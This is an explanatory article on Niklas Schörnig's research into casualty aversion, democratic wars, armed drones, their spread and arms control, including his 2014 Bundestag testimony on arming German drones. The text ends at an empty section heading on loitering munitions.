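# Niklas Schörnig on military robotics, weapon autonomy and arms control

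## Who is Niklas Schörnig, and how did he come to study military robots?

Niklas Schörnig is a German political scientist who studies why states buy military technology, how it changes their wars and whether they can agree to limit it. He works at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, in German HSFK). The institute belongs to the Leibniz Association, a German research network, and its staff advise members of parliament and ministries. Since around 2010 Schörnig has written mostly about military robots, first armed drones and later weapons that pick out their own targets.

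Berlin Science Week, where Schörnig spoke in 2024, introduced him as a political scientist and economist. His background in economics shows in his dissertation on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s, which he wrote as a doctoral candidate at PRIF. Goethe University Frankfurt awarded him the doctorate in 2005, and PRIF hired him as a researcher the same year. He returned to the university as a visiting professor of international relations in 2011/12. By 2022 he headed PRIF's research group on emerging technology, order and stability. In February 2025 he was still a senior research fellow at PRIF, according to the author note in *Emerging Technologies*, an online course unit he wrote with the political scientist Frank Sauer. He is also a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who press for limits on military robots.

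A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. The wider term "uncrewed system" (older texts say "unmanned") also covers vehicles on land and at sea. The armed drones in Schörnig's earlier work, such as the American Reaper, are mostly MALE (medium altitude, long endurance) drones, which can stay over an area for many hours while a crew on the ground watches through the cameras and decides whether to fire. A loitering munition also circles in search of a target, but it destroys itself in the attack.

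Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. The UN abbreviates "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as LAWS. Specialists describe the human role by a person's place in the "loop" from finding a target to firing on it. A Reaper crew is *in* the loop because it must approve each attack. An officer who watches a ship's automatic gun shoot at incoming missiles and can stop the gun is *on* the loop. If nobody plays any part after activation, people are *out of* the loop.

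Arms control means agreed or self-imposed limits on weapons, their spread or their use. It is preventive when the limits come before armed forces field the weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States adopted that ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and have discussed autonomous weapons under the same treaty in Geneva since 2014. Many participants there want to require "meaningful human control", which means real human influence over decisions to use force. Any such rule raises the problem of verification, which means checking that the parties comply.

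### What arms makers promise their customers

Schörnig came to military robots through two subjects, the arms industry and the theory of democracy. Casualty aversion, the reluctance of a public or a government to accept deaths among its own soldiers, connects the two. In the 1990s many strategists considered it the great weakness of Western armies. Gerhard Kümmel and Nina Leonhard, researchers at the German armed forces' institute for social science, trace the debate in *Death, the Military and Society* (2005). Its best-known voice was the American strategist Edward Luttwak, who held that the American public would no longer tolerate even very low losses, partly because families had become smaller and parents with one child have more to lose than parents with several. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* quotes Henry Kissinger as saying in 1999,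 "America now is not willing to take casualties."

That sentence can mean two things, as Lachmann, Sheinheit and colleagues point out in discussing the "Vietnam syndrome". Americans might refuse to tolerate deaths only in a long or inconclusive war, in which case their government needs overwhelming force and a quick win, which was General Colin Powell's approach in the 1991 Gulf war. Or they might refuse to tolerate any deaths, in which case the government needs weapons that keep its soldiers out of range altogether, and this creates a market for robots.

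Few people had tested whether casualty aversion changed what states do. In *The Vision of War without Casualties*, Schörnig and Lembcke (2006) approached the question by studying how companies sell weapons. They collected 587 advertisements for weapon systems, all from Western-style democracies, from fifteen volumes of *Jane's International Defence Review*, a trade magazine for officers and procurement officials. They compared the adverts using multivariate analysis, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, and controlled for the most prominent explanations in the casualty debate. They concluded that casualty aversion is an important selling argument for modern weapons and has become more important since the end of the cold war.

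Advertising space costs money, and a firm that misjudges its customers wastes it, so the adverts are a fair record of what the industry believes defence ministries want to hear. They are much weaker evidence of what the ministries want, because a manufacturer might be trying to create demand rather than meet it, and no advert can show that a contract followed. The adverts are also aimed at professionals rather than voters, and an officer has good reason to like a vehicle that protects its crew, regardless of public opinion at home. Since the sample contains only Western-style democracies, it can't show whether firms in authoritarian states advertise in the same way.

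Axel Heck, a political scientist at Kiel University, later examined one such advert, in which Lockheed Martin presented its SCALPEL bomb as a kind of surgical instrument. He argued that talk of precision helps to sustain the illusion of an "ethical war". The promise of precision concerns the people being bombed, whereas Schörnig and Lembcke had asked about the soldiers on the side dropping the bombs. The two promises often appear together, but they address different worries, and the same difference appears when politicians argue about going to war.

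### The same norms, for peace and for war

Scholars of the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, have long disputed whether fear of losses restrains democracies. Some hold the "monadic" view that democracies are more peaceful towards all states. Most hold the "dyadic" view that the peace exists only between democracies, which otherwise fight about as much as other states. Geis, Müller and Schörnig (2010), in *Liberale Demokratien und Krieg*, note that even supporters of the monadic view concede that its statistical evidence is much weaker than that for the dyadic view.

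Harald Müller, then PRIF's director, thought the peace and the wars might have the same cause. He called this an antinomy, a contradiction that follows from a theory's own premises, and developed the idea in several articles, including Müller (2004), *The Antinomy of Democratic Peace*. Geis and her co-authors apply it to each of the standard explanations of why democracies are peaceful.

Citizens die in wars and pay for them through taxes, so governments that want re-election hesitate to fight. But the same calculation can make war acceptable if governments expect fewer deaths and less expense. Schörnig and his co-authors list what has reduced both since the cold war: high-tech weapons, private security companies, allies who share the burden, and opponents much weaker than the intervening coalition. Schörnig later applied this antinomy to robots in *Robot Warriors* and, with Sauer, in "Killer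 Drones". He and his co-authors also caution that democracies need some other motive to go to war, a point that is easy to lose in the later debate.

Liberal norms can give people reasons both to avoid war and to fight. People who settle their quarrels by compromise at home should prefer to do the same abroad. But they also believe in human rights, so a dictator who massacres his subjects gives them a reason to fight that a more cynical public would not have. International organisations also give their members a place to negotiate, but membership creates duties of loyalty, so a state may join a war it would never have started alone.

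A theory that can explain both peace and war risks explaining nothing, so the team proposed that national identity determines which of the two the norms favour. To test this, they compared seven democracies (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States) before three wars of choice, meaning wars not needed for self-defence or national survival. PRIF's *Causes of the Differences in War Involvement of Democracies since 1990* describes the 1991 Gulf war as fought for international order, the Kosovo war of 1999 as a humanitarian intervention and the Iraq war of 2003 as aimed at democratic regime change. The team left out Afghanistan because the United States and its allies regarded that war as self-defence. The results appeared in the book *The Militant Face of Democracy* (Müller, Geis and Schörnig 2013), for which Schörnig wrote the chapter on Australia.

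### What 781 speeches contained

The project centres on counting arguments made in parliament. The researchers aimed for 50 randomly drawn speeches per country and war, and took every usable speech where there were fewer, for a total of 781. A speech qualified only if the speaker took a clear position on sending the country's own armed troops. The period ended on the day the war began, because publics tend to rally behind their government after that. Two people separately coded each speech for the presence or absence of 45 possible arguments, and a third joined in if they disagreed. In the trial run the coders reached a reliability of 0.64, which the researchers call acceptable for such a long list.

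Parliaments differ in how many arguments a typical speaker packs in, so raw percentages mislead. The team therefore divided the share of speakers who used an argument by the average share for all 45 arguments in that country and war:

relevance of argument *i* = *A*<sub>i</sub> / ((*A*<sub>1</sub> + … + *A*<sub>45</sub>) / 45)

Suppose 30% of speakers in each of two countries mention national security. If 10% of speakers use the average argument in the first country and 20% in the second, national security has a relevance of 3 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The team averaged these values over the wars, then added up the averages for the arguments in each frame, such as power, alliances, international law or the image of the enemy. Frames with more arguments get larger totals, so it makes sense to compare the same frame across countries, but not different frames within a country.

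For the wars themselves Geis and colleagues give plain percentages.

| Share of speakers who argued that… | Gulf 1991 | Kosovo 1999 | Iraq 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| international law covers the war (supporters) | 46.4% | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| the war would enforce international law (supporters) | 70.6% | 16.1% | 41.5% |
| the opponent is an evil enemy (supporters) | 34.6% | 20.4% | 72.9% |
| the war is illegal (opponents) | 26.6% | 46.6% | 48.1% |

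The Iraq column is unusual. The UN Security Council had given a clear mandate for the Gulf war in 1991 and none for Kosovo, and the legal case for invading Iraq was far more contested than the one for the Gulf war. Even so, two in five supporters of the invasion presented it as a way to enforce the law. They relied even more on Saddam Hussein's character. When the legal case was weak, speakers appealed to the "spirit" of the law, which, in their view, the official procedures had failed to uphold because some states obstructed them.

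The book's subtitle, *Liberal Forces for Good*, refers to this. Tony Blair summed up the idea in a speech during the Kosovo war: "In the end values and interests merge." The researchers found the liberal justifications they had expected, but rarely alone. In the countries that fought most often, speakers mixed them with national interest, regional stability and national security. The researchers conclude that a war politicians justify only on liberal grounds is an ideal type. The German debate on Kosovo came closest, because members of the Bundestag hardly mentioned worries about refugees and a collapsing Balkans, though these certainly played a role in policy.

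The national differences were large. American speakers used arguments about power more, and international law less, than speakers from any other country. Swedish members of parliament did nearly the reverse. Sweden sent no combat troops to any of the three wars, only a field hospital in 1991. The Germans, who fought only in Kosovo, were closer to the Swedes than to the Americans. Müller and colleagues conclude from this that every democracy has a "weak spot", a kind of cause for which it would fight. For Sweden that would probably be a war with a UN mandate, after diplomacy had visibly failed.

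Identity explains less here than the neat match between speeches and behaviour suggests. A government that has decided to stay out of a war will produce speeches about peace and law whatever its people's deeper identity, so some of the match may exist because the decision shaped the speeches. The 2010 article acknowledges that speeches do not reveal motives, but argues that politicians choose arguments they expect to work on their audience and then have to live with them in public. That seems right, but it makes the speeches evidence about audiences more than about the causes of the decisions. Patrick Mello, who compared what democracies contributed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, found that no single factor accounts for the pattern. He traced it to combinations of public opinion, parliamentary vetoes, military capabilities, party politics and, above all, constitutional limits. The 2010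 article leaves out domestic institutions for reasons of space, so the two accounts may be less opposed than they look.

### Are democracies really afraid of losses?

The count of speeches also provides evidence on casualty aversion. Most speakers ignored the opposing camp's arguments. Of those who wanted to go to war, 15% conceded that deaths among their own soldiers were a valid worry, but only 6.1% said the same about foreign civilians. Opponents of war raised foreign civilian deaths more often (31.4%) than deaths among their own troops (25.2%). The figures for supporters count concessions, while those for opponents count their own arguments, so they can be compared within each camp but not between them. Geis and colleagues interpret the supporters' concessions as insurance by politicians who assume that voters rank the lives of their own soldiers above those of foreign civilians.

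Concern for the country's own soldiers was especially strong in the American and Australian debates, and both countries went to war more often than Germany or Sweden. This may be because soldiers' deaths become a topic in countries whose governments are about to send soldiers to war. That is a simpler explanation than the idea that casualty-averse democracies fight anyway and look for safer ways to do it.

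Voters were not especially reluctant either. In ten of the thirteen decisions to take part in one of these wars, national polls beforehand showed a majority in favour. The exceptions were Canada in 1991 and Britain and Australia in 2003, where the governments took part anyway. But people polled before a war have not yet seen its casualties, which is why the German evidence is useful.

Kümmel and Leonhard concluded in a 2005 study that German society may be less "casualty shy" than people commonly expected and feared. In *Casualty Shyness and Democracy in Germany* (2004), they had explained that the country's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, had little experience of violent death, and that observers expected both the public and politicians to shrink from it. For the 2005 study, they chose six incidents in which German soldiers died on missions abroad, counting accidents as well as combat deaths.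 One was in Cambodia, where the Bundeswehr suffered its first death on such a mission, one was in Georgia and four were in Afghanistan. They compared how the responsible politicians and senior officers reacted and what the press wrote.

They offer two explanations without choosing between them. Germans may have learned, as the world changed, to accept deaths for the right cause, or they may not care much about the armed forces and regard a soldier's death as the military's own business. The evidence cannot settle this, because they studied only six incidents and tracked elites and newspapers, not the public directly. Calm press coverage of a handful of deaths also does not show how people would react to hundreds.

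Schörnig's later argument depends a good deal on which explanation is right. If Germans accept losses for a cause they believe in, casualties still restrain a government whose cause is doubtful, and a weapon that removes the risk removes that restraint. If they are indifferent, the restraint was already weak and robots change less than he fears. Governments could still buy such weapons in either case, because a defence minister acts on what he expects voters to do. Kümmel and Leonhard found German society less casualty-shy than people feared, but the fear alone may be enough to create demand for robots.

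## Why does he think Western military robots could backfire?

Schörnig first applied these ideas to robots at length in *Robot Warriors* (2010), the hundredth issue of PRIF's report series. He wrote that more than 45 states already owned drones or were developing them, and he identified two trends. Armed forces were mounting weapons on drones previously used only for surveillance, so that one machine could both find a target and hit it, with no need to call in a jet or an artillery battery. They were also automating more of the drones' work, so the machines needed less and less steering by hand.

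Every army can use machines for "dirty, dull, or dangerous" work, but Schörnig thought Western governments found drones especially tempting. Their voters were growing uneasy about the deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a drone takes a soldier's place on the battlefield.

Drones were spreading, and he could easily think of situations in which having them would lead a government to use force it would otherwise have avoided. Experts already disagreed about whether the CIA's drone strikes near the border between Pakistan and Afghanistan were legal. He expected that if armed drones also became autonomous, it would be unclear who was responsible for the deaths they caused. He therefore wanted arms control, starting with voluntary restraint, before the West lost its technological lead and with it the power to set the terms. He doubted this would work, because Germany, usually one of the strongest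 advocates of arms control, was itself joining the trend toward military robots.

The weak point of this advice is its timing, because a state has the most influence over the rules when it is ahead and has the least reason to want them. The advice makes sense only if the lead is worth less than it seems, as Schörnig argued two years later with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich.

### The casualty trap and the "silver bullet"

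Sauer and Schörnig (2012) begin *Killer drones* by counting the states with military drones. They distrusted the common claim that 40 or more states were developing them, because much of the data behind it was hearsay. Instead they used the *Military Balance*, a yearbook of the world's armed forces, which listed 34 states with medium or heavy drones. Of these, 24 scored 6 or higher on Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 (strongly autocratic) to 10 (strongly democratic).

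The obvious explanation for democracies' interest in drones is money, since rich states can afford them and most rich states are democracies. Sauer and Schörnig reply that every defence budget is limited, so states have to choose what to buy. In 2004 the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, in favour of drones that were slow, easy to detect and technically inferior. This shows that states don't always choose the best technology, but not that democracy was the reason. Showing that would require a comparison of rich democracies with equally rich autocracies, which the count does not provide.

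They start their own explanation with wars of choice, in which voters tolerate fewer losses than in a fight for national survival. Victory in such wars is also hard to define, and the aims may change, so the public can suddenly turn against the war if soldiers keep dying without visible progress. In a 2009 paper on the German government and Afghanistan, Schörnig had called the result the "casualty trap", in which a government halts operations to avoid more deaths and therefore cannot complete the mission.

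Governments have tried to keep their own soldiers out of danger by hiring private military companies, which attract less public scrutiny, or by combining air power with local ground troops. Sauer and Schörnig think the results have been mixed and that governments prefer to replace soldiers with technology. *Future Threats*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, similarly describes President Obama as facing mounting deaths and public unease about America's wars, with drones looking like a "panacea weapon". Cruise missiles and heavy bombs would also protect soldiers, but they kill bystanders, which offends liberal norms and may break the law of war.

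Drones seem to avoid this conflict, which is why Sauer and Schörnig call them a "silver bullet" for democratic leaders. They look cheap because they need no life-support systems and their pilots cost less to train and employ, and they keep the crew out of danger. They could also make it easier to obey the law of war, since a crew can watch a target for hours, wait for the best moment and fire a small, precise missile. In the air war over Yugoslavia, NATO's jets had to stay above a minimum height to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. A drone can fly lower because it has no pilot on board.

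### How the promises could fail

Sauer and Schörnig then argue that each of these advantages may disappear or turn into its opposite. The cost advantage, for example, may not last because the pioneers must keep spending to stay ahead of their imitators. Much of a drone consists of civilian technology, including the airframe, the engine and the control software, so other states can copy it. They can pick the designs that worked without paying for the pioneers' research and mistakes. China based its first few drones on foreign models and by 2010 was showing around 25 types at arms fairs, some of them armed. NATO states had also rushed immature drones into service, and other states might get the technology from each one that crashed, like the American drone lost in Iran in 2011.

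Even the running costs were uncertain. Sauer and Schörnig cite the journalist David Axe, who reported that a single Predator or Reaper needs up to 170 people to launch, fly, recover and repair it and to handle its images. The figure shows that "unmanned" aircraft still need many people, but it comes without a matching figure for a crewed jet, which also needs mechanics and people to study its pictures. Sauer and Schörnig write that the question of cost is not yet settled.

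On casualties, Sauer and Schörnig draw on the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who thought that overwhelming Western superiority encourages terrorism. An enemy who cannot reach the drone crew may attack civilians in the crew's home country, whom democracies value even more than their soldiers. They name no such attack that drones provoked, so this part of the argument is plausible but not backed by an example. Strikes that anger the local population may also strengthen extremists and prolong the war. They add that if rival powers also build up their drone fleets, the resulting arms races could make war between states more likely.

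The threshold argument, which matters most for the rest of Schörnig's work, is that once technology takes soldiers out of danger, leaders will support missions they would otherwise have rejected. Sauer and Schörnig accept that a state owes its troops the best protection available, but they argue that providing it can make the next war easier to start. They think even unarmed drones have this effect, because drones supply intelligence without risk to soldiers.

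Their example is the 2011 intervention in Libya. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 American law, generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Obama's lawyers argued that he needed no authorisation because the operation was limited, involved no American ground troops and so carried no risk of American casualties.

The Libya case is a good example of how low risk can weaken a democratic check on war. It is weaker evidence about drones, because crewed jets did most of the bombing and the lawyers' reasoning would apply to any air campaign against an enemy who can hardly shoot back. It also doesn't show that Obama would have stayed out if the risk had been greater.

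On the law of war, Sauer and Schörnig thought estimates of civilian deaths from the strikes in Pakistan suggested that drones were less discriminate than their supporters had hoped. But those estimates differed too wildly to settle the matter, and the fair comparison would be with the bombing raid or ground offensive that might have taken place instead.

Military robots also raise a moral problem that better aim would not solve. Kahn held that a soldier may kill an enemy because each puts the other at risk. A pilot who fires from the other side of the globe takes no such risk, so Kahn concluded that riskless warfare resembles police work, which has much stricter rules. It is also unclear whether an enemy may lawfully attack an off-duty drone pilot on her way home.

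Responsibility becomes harder to assign once weapons choose their own targets, which Sauer and Schörnig expected to happen eventually. A court can try a soldier who breaks the law. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a robot did the same, punishing a designer or commander who couldn't have foreseen its act would be unjust, and punishing the robot would be meaningless. Others reply that a robot programmed to obey is just an instrument, so its commander remains responsible. Sauer and Schörnig doubt that a machine can be both autonomous and a mere instrument, since autonomous machines are built to find solutions nobody programmed. This problem doesn't arise with a Reaper drone, because its crew decides when to fire.

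The article ends more mildly than its title suggests. Sauer and Schörnig write that drones do not in themselves violate international law, can protect people and may be cheaper in some respects. In a footnote they mention that a lower threshold might even have an "upside" if it helped states protect foreign populations from atrocities, but they leave that aside. They want democracies to debate the long-term effects of drones and the option of arms control before buying more.

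### Do drones make people readier to fight?

Sauer and Schörnig built a theory and illustrated it, but they did not measure whether drones change anyone's mind about a war. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) cite Sauer and Schörnig's article among the main statements of the threshold argument and test the argument in an experiment. They paid 3,784 Americans, recruited online, 40 cents each to read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen and answer questions about it.

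The story came in twelve versions, each with roughly 300 readers. The attackers were ground troops, drones or piloted jets. They were sent to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments or save a foreign government from violent overthrow. In the drone versions, no American personnel would be at risk, and in the jet versions, the enemy probably had no weapons that could hit an aircraft.

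Readers preferred drones to ground troops for all four purposes, as Schörnig would expect, but the differences were small. The average answer for every version lay between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove", and using drones instead of ground troops shifted opinion about as much as the reader's gender did. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could tip the balance when the public is almost evenly split, but would not make an unpopular war popular.

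Readers preferred drones to jets for every purpose except stopping mass killings, for which they preferred jets, a result Walsh and Schulzke could not explain. It fits the theory poorly because humanitarian intervention is the standard example of a war of choice, where one would expect a risk-free weapon to matter most. It also gives little encouragement to those who hope drones will make it easier to rescue people from massacre.

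Walsh and Schulzke repeated the test in a later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), with a single purpose, an attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. They used a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and a second group of 1,202 online workers. In both groups, there was no statistically significant difference between support for drones and support for jets. Ground troops received less support. In the representative sample, the odds that a reader would give the attack the fullest support were 28% lower for ground troops than for drones.

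The answers to the follow-up questions help explain why. Readers expected more American deaths from a ground attack, but the type of attack made no clear difference to how many civilian deaths they expected or how likely they thought it was to succeed. This supports the idea that people like drones because drones protect soldiers. It also suggests that removing the pilot adds little once the enemy can't shoot back, which fits the Libyan case. On this evidence, air power against weak opponents lowers the threshold, and drones are one form of it.

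In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke showed respondents pairs of attack plans that differed in several respects, this time without mentioning American casualties. A high risk of civilian deaths reduced support more than the use of ground troops did. People who had read that a weapon was accurate also felt more disappointment and regret about civilian deaths than those who had read that it was less accurate, even though the outcome was the same. Promising precision may therefore restrain governments a little, because it makes the public less forgiving when a strike kills civilians.

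These experiments test only part of what Schörnig claims. They measure whether people approve of starting an attack, but the casualty trap arises later, when deaths have mounted without success. A weapon that hardly affects the decision to start a war might still make it much easier to continue one. The experiments also measure the opinions of ordinary Americans, while Sauer and Schörnig were writing about leaders, who may overestimate how much voters fear losses. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that politicians can ignore public opinion, at least until the next election.

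So the evidence neither refutes the threshold argument nor justifies much confidence in it. Schörnig has sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. In *Autonome Drohnen*, he and Koch state as a fact that drones have clearly lowered the threshold for military interventions.

Other research concerns crises between states. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) examines the common fear that remote weapons will make states use force more often. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), which introduces Lin-Greenberg's later book on the subject, contrasts NATO's responses to Russian drones and jets. Russia has frequently flown drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically try to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. Governments do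 seem quicker to send drones than crewed aircraft, and quicker to fire at them. But no pilot dies when a drone is shot down, so the side that loses it has less reason to retaliate, and more frequent small clashes need not lead to more wars.

### Who uses armed drones?

Schörnig's warning that drones would spread has held up much better. In *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), CNTR, a German research cluster on arms control that includes PRIF, lists the states that had used armed drones by 2023. The list leaves out non-state groups.

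| Year | States using armed drones for the first time | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2003 | United States | 1 |
| 2004–2007 | Israel | 2 |
| 2008–2014 | United Kingdom | 3 |
| 2015 | Pakistan | 4 |
| 2016–2017 | Nigeria, Iran, Turkey, Azerbaijan, Iraq | 9 |
| 2018 | United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| 2019 | France, Russia | 12 |
| 2020 | Libya | 13 |
| 2021 | Ethiopia, Morocco | 15 |
| 2022 | Ukraine, Burkina Faso, Mali | 18 |
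| 2023 | Sudan, Uzbekistan | 20 |

The total may be slightly low, because *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) also reports drone attacks by Saudi Arabia. Many more states own such weapons. Only three states had armed drones before 2011, according to the same researchers' figures, reported by the news site DroneXL (2020). Another 18 had obtained them by 2019, and 11 of those bought them from China. The Western lead that Schörnig wanted to use for arms control lasted only a few years after he wrote.

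He and Sauer only partly foresaw how drones would spread. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had objected that drones would not decide wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down. The war in Ukraine has largely proved them right about MALE drones, which CNTR reports no longer play a role there after some early successes.

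Small, cheap drones have become very important instead. On average, it took six to ten of them to destroy a Russian tank, and Ukraine planned to build a million in 2024. They come largely from civilian technology, as Sauer and Schörnig had warned, and they favour poorer states and armed groups. A single missile for the Patriot air defence system costs more than five million dollars, so even a rich country struggles to defend itself against large numbers of cheap drones.

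The evidence is weaker for the claim that drones appeal especially to democracies. The first three users were all democracies, but France is the only long-established democracy among the next seventeen. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) statistically analysed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They found that up to 2010, a state's type of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued armed drones. From 2011 on, non-democracies were significantly more likely to obtain them, because China had begun exporting them.

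The first of these findings covers the years just before Sauer and Schörnig made their count. Both results can be right, since the count included unarmed surveillance drones. Democracies may have been ahead in large drones overall without being more eager to arm them. That still weakens the argument, because the promise of war without casualties applies above all to armed drones.

Schörnig could answer that he never thought drones appealed only to democracies. He wrote in 2010 that all countries had an interest in them, and autocrats have their own reasons to want them. Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict* quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected drones to make democracies in particular more likely to attack suspected militants, while dictators might use them for repression at home.

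The record of use fits this distinction fairly well. Turkey used armed drones at home against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria used them against Boko Haram, Iraq used them against Islamic State, and Ukraine is using them to defend itself against an invasion. None of these governments was choosing whether to enter a distant war, so the threshold argument hardly applies to them. It applies to states such as the United States, Britain and France when they consider intervening abroad. A list of drone users can't show how often such states would have stayed out of a war if they had no drones.

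## What did he argue about arming German drones, and can drones be limited?

Germany spent about ten years deciding whether to arm its drones. The Bundeswehr had flown the unarmed Israeli Heron on missions abroad since 2010. Defence minister Thomas de Maizière started the process of buying armed drones in 2011, according to Behörden Spiegel (2025), a newspaper for the German public sector. The plan drew little public attention until the summer of 2012, when the television programme *Panorama* accused the ministry of rearming without a debate. Reporters pressed the ministry's spokesman, and within days de Maizière was defending the plan in public.

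He also said that weapons were "ethically neutral", which he later partly took back. Schörnig recounts this in "Viele Fragen – kaum Antworten" ("Many questions, hardly any answers"), his chapter in a book on high-tech wars from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the Green party's foundation. Schörnig thought the remark narrowed the debate to ethics. In 2013 a scandal over the Euro Hawk, a reconnaissance drone that cannot carry weapons, confused the debate further, because parts of the media treated the two projects as one.

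Schörnig (2013), in *Vom Ende her denken! Woran es der deutschen Drohnendebatte mangelt* ("Think it through from the end! What the German drone debate lacks"), argued that Germans were discussing the wrong question. On the question they were discussing, his view was close to the minister's. He thought drones were less "surgical" than their supporters claimed but certainly no less accurate than other weapons, and that a state could legally use them in a lawful armed conflict. He expected the unease about killing from a distance to fade, as it had with snipers. Soldiers despised even the snipers on their own side as late as the Vietnam war, but nobody disapproves of them today.

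Schörnig worried about what would come later. He asked whether armed drones would still protect German soldiers once the enemy had them too, what they would do to regions already full of weapons, and whether terrorists might use simple ones against civilians or politicians. Peter Singer, an American drone expert, had likened the drones of the time to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Schörnig added that hardly anyone who saw aircraft in the First World War imagined what bombers would do to civilians a few decades later. He concluded that it might soon not matter that the drones of 2013 had been acceptable.

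This is a better argument for diplomacy than it is against buying drones. Germany was considering a small fleet, and its decision would have had little effect on what China exported or what terrorists built. Schörnig may have seen this, because a year later he asked parliament to work for international limits whatever it decided about the purchase.

### What he told the defence committee in 2014

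The Bundestag's defence committee held a public hearing on armed drones on 30 June 2014. In his written testimony, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, Schörnig (2014) rejected the idea that an armed drone is just a combat aircraft whose pilot sits somewhere else. Combatants have been moving further from their targets for centuries, he argued, but a pilot who faces no risk at all during the fight is a radical break. He thought armed robots might change war as much as the rifle did. He then went through the arguments made by supporters of armed drones.

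He gave the most weight to protecting soldiers. He argued that citizens whom the state sends into danger, whether soldiers, police officers or firefighters, have the same right to a high degree of protection. But he denied that this argument overrides all others. If military superiority always protects a country's own troops, the argument can justify any weapon, so parliament still has to weigh each weapon's benefits against its dangers.

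Supporters wanted armed drones to help patrols that came under fire and needed air support at once. Lieutenant General Müllner, then head of the air force, complained that the public associated armed drones with America's targeted killings, when the Bundeswehr would use them to prevent ambushes. Schörnig did not dispute that a drone could help such a patrol, but in his chapter for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung he asked where the patrols would be, since German troops were leaving Afghanistan. Mali later became one such place, and the Bundeswehr flew unarmed drones over its mission there.

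He found practically no public evidence that drones were much cheaper than fighter jets. They cost less to buy, but they also do less. A Reaper can fly only where nobody seriously tries to shoot it down, and it can take on only a fraction of a jet's missions. He expected that a drone able to replace jets more widely would cost far more, and possibly more than the jets. Germany eventually chose the Heron TP. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a magazine critical of the project, put the lease of five aircraft at over a billion euros, with weapons likely to add another 100 million or more. That figure does not settle whether drones are cheaper, because a lease is hard to compare with the purchase price of a jet.

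Supporters claimed that drones' precision means they kill fewer civilians than other air strikes. Schörnig called this plausible but unproven, and cited estimates of the proportion of civilians among people killed by American drones in Pakistan. The *Long War Journal*, a conservative American website, put it at about 5.7% since 2006. Figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London for 2004 to 2014 ranged from 11% to 41%.

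The second range is so wide partly because of how he calculated it. The Bureau publishes a lowest and a highest estimate for civilian deaths, and does the same for all deaths:

lowest share = fewest civilian deaths / most deaths overall ≈ 11%

highest share = most civilian deaths / fewest deaths overall ≈ 41%

Both extremes are unlikely, because if more civilians died than in the low estimate, the total was probably higher too. The true range is therefore narrower than Schörnig's figures suggest, but his conclusion that the data do not prove the supporters' claim still holds. He also pointed out that targeted killing shows drones at their best, because the crew can take its time. Nobody knew whether drones would be as precise in the middle of a battle.

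In GIDS's *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* (2020), a paper from the Bundeswehr's think tank, Franke and Scheidt replied that such objections rest mainly on American programmes. They compared American strikes with British ones, and American strikes under different political rules, and found that the rules greatly affect how many civilians die. Franke made a similar point in *Internationale Politik* (2021). She argued that drones can be more precise than crewed aircraft, but that this depends on checked intelligence, careful preparation and clear orders to avoid civilian deaths.

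That is a good answer to anyone who expects German drones to kill as many civilians as the CIA's did. It also weakens the case for buying them, because if the outcome depends on the rules, a government can't present precision as a benefit of the weapon itself. Schörnig had wanted the German government to set such a rule by stating at the highest level that it considers the targeted killing of suspected terrorists illegal and always will. A general promise to obey international law was not enough for him, because President Obama said that America's strikes obeyed it too.

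Schörnig was most dismissive of the claim that drones would help defend Germany and its allies. Predators, Reapers and Heron TPs are practically useless in contested airspace, and any state that attacked NATO would have proper air defences. Three months after Russia annexed Crimea, he called such an attack "unlikely". He underestimated the danger of war in Europe, but he was right about how these drones would fare in one, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

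### Surprise attack and escalation

Schörnig then testified about the dangers, citing an estimate that 87 states had military drones in the summer of 2013, up from 76 about a year earlier. The increase may be smaller than it looks, since the figure of 87 came from Singer and the figure of 76 from the US Government Accountability Office, and they may have counted differently. Few of these drones carried weapons, but he expected other states to follow the American example. Hamas and Hezbollah already had unarmed drones.

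He argued that armed drones would make neighbours in heavily armed regions feel more threatened and would speed up any fighting. A government that risks no pilot may also attempt secret or offensive operations it would otherwise avoid. His example was the "decapitation strike", a surprise attack on a country's political and military leaders. He also repeated his warning about a lower threshold for war. He did not think better technology guaranteed victory, because an enemy with inferior drones might use them in unexpected ways.

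The fear of decapitation strikes fits badly with his point about air defence, because a drone too slow and visible to survive over a battlefield is a poor weapon against a well-guarded capital. The fear makes more sense for the stealthy drones that companies were then developing, or for small drones launched from nearby.

He was right that inferior drones could be used in unexpected ways. The Islamic State dropped grenades on American forces in Iraq from small drones, and in Ukraine both sides fly modified racing drones into tanks.

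### From the Heron TP to loitering munitions

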